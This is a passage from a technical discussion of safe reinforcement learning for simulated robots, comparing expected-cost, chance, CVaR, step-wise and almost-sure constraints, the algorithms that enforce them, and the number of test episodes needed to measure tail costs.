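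TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the same robot was 59.56 ± 117.37. About 290 violations per episode in a fifth of the test episodes, and almost none in the rest, would give these figures. One of the five policies may have failed in every episode, in which case a user could discard it and keep the other four. Alternatively, all five may have failed in a fifth of their episodes, which would leave none of them usable.

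The mean cost of each policy would show which policies meet the limit, and for five or ten seeds these means fit on one line of a table. The table should also include the limit. Three of the four reviewers of the FOCOPS paper asked Zhang and colleagues to add the cost limits to the results, because without them it was hard to tell which algorithms had met the constraint.

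## Limits on single episodes and single steps

Suppose a robot may average at most 25 violations per episode. One policy commits exactly 25 in every episode, while another commits none in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Both meet the limit, but for a HalfCheetah, 250 violations are 12.5 seconds of speeding in a 50-second run. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that a Lagrange multiplier responds only to the gap between the mean cost and the limit. It therefore doesn't distinguish between these two policies.

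The uneven policy is about as bad as the limit allows. Episode costs can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, if their mean is 25, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more.

### Four stricter limits

Let C be the total cost of an episode and d the limit.

- A chance constraint limits the probability of a costly episode: P(C > d) ≤ δ.
- A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the mean cost of the worst episodes, for instance the costliest 10%.
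- An almost-sure limit requires C ≤ d in every episode, or more exactly with probability 1.
- A step limit requires the cost of every single step to stay under a threshold.

With F⁻¹(u) as the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay within, the CVaR of the worst fraction α is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

(Papers differ on whether they label the worst 10% as 0.1 or 0.9.)

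| Requirement | 25 every time | 0 or 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost at most 25 | met | met |
| At most 10% of episodes above 25 | met | met, exactly |
| Worst 10% average at most 25 | met | exceeded, at 250 |
| Every episode at most 25 | met | exceeded |
| No violation at any step | broken in every episode | broken in 10% of episodes |

The uneven policy passes the chance constraint because that constraint ignores how far an episode's cost exceeds the limit. CVaR averages the costs of the worst episodes, so it is never lower than the matching quantile. A policy whose worst 10% of episodes average at most 25 therefore exceeds 25 in at most 10% of its episodes.

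An experimenter can check a chance constraint by recording only whether each complete episode stayed within the limit. Estimating CVaR requires the actual cost of each episode, and enough episodes to sample the high-cost tail well. An almost-sure limit requires a proof about the system, because no number of test runs can establish it. Even a thousand runs without a violation are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. A step limit also requires such a proof, and any test of it must record the speed at every step, because an episode's total or average doesn't show the peaks.

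### Training against a bad tail

Chance constraints are awkward to train on. The expected cost is a sum of expected step costs, so an algorithm can give each action its own cost advantage, but a probability doesn't split up this way. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) restates the constraint P(C > d) ≤ δ as the equivalent requirement that the (1 − δ) quantile of the cost be at most d, and puts a Lagrange multiplier on that quantile.

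The quantile isn't a sum of step costs either. Under smoothness assumptions, however, adding an extra cost at each step can provably make it behave like one. This extra cost depends on the policy, but its value for one policy is a good approximation for nearby policies, so the method works for small updates.

The algorithm also has to estimate the quantile from episodes that rarely reach it. Jung and colleagues fit a Weibull curve to the tail:

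$$P(C>x)=\exp\!\big(-(x/\beta)^{k}\big),$$

where a neural network learns β and k for each state. With β = 10, the cost that 5% of episodes exceed is 17.3 if k is 2 and 30.0 if k is 1. A normal distribution always has a tail that thins out roughly as fast as k = 2, so assuming one could make a policy with a heavier tail look safe. In their experiments, the algorithm met the chance constraint by the end of training.

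Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a primal-dual method, limits CVaR instead. Its cost critic learns the distribution of future cost rather than only its mean, and the training objective penalises the tail of that distribution. In the version that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the critic predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and assumes a normal distribution, so the average of the worst 10% is μ + 1.755σ. The uneven policy has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 75, so the formula gives 157, but the true average of its worst 10% is 250.

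A critic that predicts a set of quantiles avoids the assumption. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), predicts 16 quantiles and penalises the average of the highest four.

CVaR can also apply to the tail of steps, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses it this way on the robot's speed. The robot that alternates between speeds 4 and 0 has an average speed of 2, but its fastest 10% of steps average 4.

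### The remaining budget as part of the state

An ordinary policy doesn't know how much cost it has already run up, so it can't become more careful as the limit approaches. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the robot's observations. It starts at d and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma_c,$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost, which they set to 1 in their experiments. While z is at least zero the robot earns its usual reward. Once z is negative, every step brings a fixed penalty instead. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy, with no multiplier.

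If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss would meet the limit with probability 1. In practice, training needs a finite penalty, so this guarantee no longer holds exactly. Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of 200 for a double pendulum. Penalties of 10,000 and above produced more bad episodes, which they attributed to numerical problems.

The double pendulum shows why limits on single episodes matter even without random dynamics. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté's version of TRPO did best overall. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the policy, it became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. In a harder navigation task, Sauté still exceeded the limit in a few episodes, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian got more reward on average but exceeded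 the limit regularly.

Once the budget is used up, the fixed penalty is the same for a fast step as for a slow one, so it gives a running robot no reason to slow down. A Hopper could even avoid further penalties by falling over, which ends the episode. These are predictions, because Sootla and colleagues tested neither Hopper nor any other speed-limit task.

### Costs that cannot offset each other

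A budget still lets the robot choose when to spend it. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the excess at each step:

$$\sum_t \max(0,\;c_t-\tau),$$

where τ is the most that a step may cost. Slow steps count as zero and can't cancel fast ones.

Step-wise violation again changes the order of the three robots compared earlier under a speed limit of 2. Over 1,000 steps, the robot that alternates between 4 and 0 has a step-wise violation of 1,000, although its average speed equals the limit. The robot that sprints at 10 for 25 steps has 200, and the one at a steady 2.1 has only 100. Counting violations instead would rank the steady robot worst, because it exceeds the limit at every step.

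Staying within a step limit requires planning ahead, because a robot may be in a permitted state but already moving too fast to avoid a forbidden one. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, initially assumes that every state is safe. As it learns which states are unsafe, it works backwards to find the potentially unsafe ones, then picks the best action among those not known to lead to either kind. Its total violation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. But SUCBVI needs a finite set of states, and it learns which are unsafe by entering them. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends the measure of violation to costs that depend on the action as well as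 the state.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use "stepwise" differently, for a limit on the expected cost at one particular time step. A robot that moves at speed 4 in half its episodes and stands still in the rest would meet a limit of 2 on expected speed at every step. With high probability, their algorithms keep every policy within its limits during learning, but the strongest version must be given a strictly safe policy and its costs in advance.

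An existing budget can also be used to set a limit for each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a threshold for each action from the remaining budget, the remaining time and other information. In the simplest case, the threshold is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. If a robot has a budget of 2,000 for 1,000 steps and averages 2.4 per step over the first 500, it has 800 left, or 1.6 for each remaining step.

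### A safe way back from every state

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* requires the robot to stay in the safe set at every step. Its method, PS2-RL, always keeps a way back to safety available.

1. The designer finds a small region around a steady state, and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside it.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly without leaving the safe set. An arrival after N steps earns βᴺ, with β below 1, and a failure earns nothing.
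3. At every step of the actual task, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state and works out which actions keep the return possible. It then replaces the task policy's action with the nearest such action.

The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how well either network has learned. A poor backup policy can rescue the robot from fewer states, which restricts the task policy more.

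The safety guarantee holds only if the dynamics are known and deterministic and the control inputs enter them linearly, though a differentiable simulator might do instead. The robot must also start in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and the controller must run fast enough to keep the robot safe between decisions.

On the earlier task of flying a quadrotor loop under a ceiling, the results were as follows. The position errors are interquartile means.

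| Method | Safe episodes | Largest violation (m) | Position error (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 2.41 | 10.62 |
| SAC with a high fixed penalty | 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.14 |
| MPS | 100% | 0 | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0 | 1.34 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0 | 0.59 |

CPO had more safe episodes than SAC-Lagrangian but a larger worst violation. CPO's position error was also seven times the radius of the loop it was supposed to fly, so the quadrotor may have stayed under the ceiling by accident. The high fixed penalty did surprisingly well, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres.

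Learning the backup policy let the quadrotor recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%. Without the action filter, the trained policy was safe in none of its episodes. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41–45% worse.

These results all come from simulations of systems with at most ten state variables. HalfCheetah has 17 observed variables, and its feet hit the ground, which makes its motion much harder to predict. PS2-RL is probably the strongest result here for a limit that applies at every step, but it may not work on the speed-limit tasks.

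### Frequency, size and duration of violations

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a violation rate (the share of training episodes over the limit) and a violation magnitude (the mean excess in those episodes). For the uneven policy, these are 10% and 225. The safe-episode fraction is one minus the violation rate.

The fraction of episodes within the limit can mislead on its own. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, 94 of 100 episodes were within the limit of 25, but the worst ten averaged 116. Four of those ten were within the limit, so the six over it averaged at least about 177.

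The timing of violations also matters, since 25 violations could be 25 isolated steps or one unbroken run, which would last 1.25 seconds on HalfCheetah. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) divide the longest run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch, then average the worst tenth of the batches in each third of training.

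In the hardest Circle2D task, an agent gets as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle. CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11 on this task. But CPO explored the boundary, and its longest runs inside the circle took up 20% of an episode in the last third of training, compared with 50% for WCSAC. Although CPO explored more safely, its final policies had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had almost no cost.

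The comparison of TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian on another circle task is less convincing. TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate (0.17 against 0.33) but much longer runs (58% of an episode against 21%). But its batches held 20 episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian's held one, and the highest of 20 values will usually exceed a single value even if the two algorithms behave identically.

Dividing by episode length hides the duration. A run of 10 steps in a 20-step episode scores the same as a run of 500 in a 1,000-step episode. Duration matters more than the peak for some hazards and less for others. In the robot-arm tests of *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), excessive force typically lasted 50 to 200 milliseconds, whereas an object the arm pushed out of place stayed there for over two seconds.

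A measure of spread can summarize this variation, but the choice of measure matters. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) recommend the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. They ran each trained policy 256 times. For SAC on Ant, the deviation in total reward was 1.7 with random starts and 119 when they added noise to the actions, so a policy that is very consistent in a clean simulator can become erratic when its actions are noisy.

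They chose the median absolute deviation because outliers barely affect it, but that also makes it a poor choice for cost. The policy with a cost of 0 or 250 has a median and a median absolute deviation of 0, so it looks perfectly consistent even though its standard deviation is 75.

### Rankings by mean and by tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, a navigation task with a limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the results over three or four training runs. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the total cost that came from the worst tenth of episodes.

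| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean of worst 10% | Share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |

Of the algorithms compared, only CPO meets the cost limit on average, but its worst episodes have higher costs than those of three algorithms that exceed the limit. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian have similar mean costs, but PPO-Lagrangian's tail cost is 70% higher.

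Stricter training didn't help on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including Sauté's budget and a CVaR critic. As they made training stricter about cost, reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

The speed-limit tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC had no violations on HalfCheetah and scored 2,868, not far below the ceiling of about 3,210. On the same robot, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had very different mean costs, 308 and 548, but nearly equal tail costs, 597 and 581. One SAC-Lagrangian policy exceeded 250 violations in 85 of 200 episodes and had low costs in many of the others, so almost no episode had a cost near the mean.

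In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the tail of the cost distribution was controllable only in running tasks. A simple explanation is that a robot can slow down and still run well, whereas hazards in a navigation task often lie where the robot has to go. Tetteh and Fleming suggest something similar, but note that because only running tasks had controllable tails, they can't separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the shape of its costs.

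### Costs that add up

For wear and energy, it is often right to limit the expected cost. Li and colleagues give resource and actuation budgets as examples of safety requirements. A motor that loses 25 units of life in every episode wears out at about the same time as one that has a 10% chance of losing 250 units in each episode and otherwise loses none. After 1,000 episodes, the expected total loss is 25,000 units for both, and the second motor's total has a standard deviation of about 2,400, less than 10% of the expected total. This argument fails if a single episode can do the damage, as when a motor overheats.

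Expected costs are also easier to optimise because the usual recursion for value functions applies directly. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) makes this point before arguing for CVaR. Sootla and colleagues concede that a limit in every episode can be too restrictive and that Lagrangian methods may need less data.

A strict enough limit on the mean cost also limits the average cost of the worst episodes. The worst 10% of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, so a mean of 2.5 guarantees that they average no more than 25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a chance constraint. If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, then at least 95% of episodes have none. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero on the Hopper and Swimmer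 speed tasks, where a mean of zero would rule out any bad episode.

These bounds are worst-case, and a milder tightening may be enough. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10, and the policy had no violations in its worst ten episodes. But its reward was 1,693, and they trained only one seed. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost instead of CVaR had no violations on any of three seeds and a higher reward of 2,948. A tail-aware objective doesn't seem necessary for speed limits, at least on HalfCheetah.

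### How many episodes a tail needs

Let q be the cost that a fraction α of episodes exceed. For n episodes and a smooth distribution, the variance of the estimated CVaR is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(C-q,\,0)\big)}{n\,\alpha^2}.$$

Dividing this by the variance of the mean, Var(C)/n, shows how many times as many episodes the tail needs for the same standard error.

| Distribution of costs | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
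| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3.7 | 21 |
| Exponential | 19 | 199 |

An exponential distribution is probably more realistic for violation counts, which are often low and occasionally very high. If such costs have a mean of 25, 100 episodes give a standard error of 2.5 for the mean and about 11 for the average of the worst 10% of episodes. Reducing the standard error for the worst 10% to 2.5 would take 1,900 episodes.

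Small samples also tend to underestimate the tail. For the policy that costs 0 or 250, the worst 10% of episodes have a true average cost of 250, but the ten costliest episodes in a test of 100 will average about 220 over repeated tests, because some tests contain fewer than ten episodes that cost 250. With only ten episodes, the estimate is the highest cost observed, which is zero 35% of the time.
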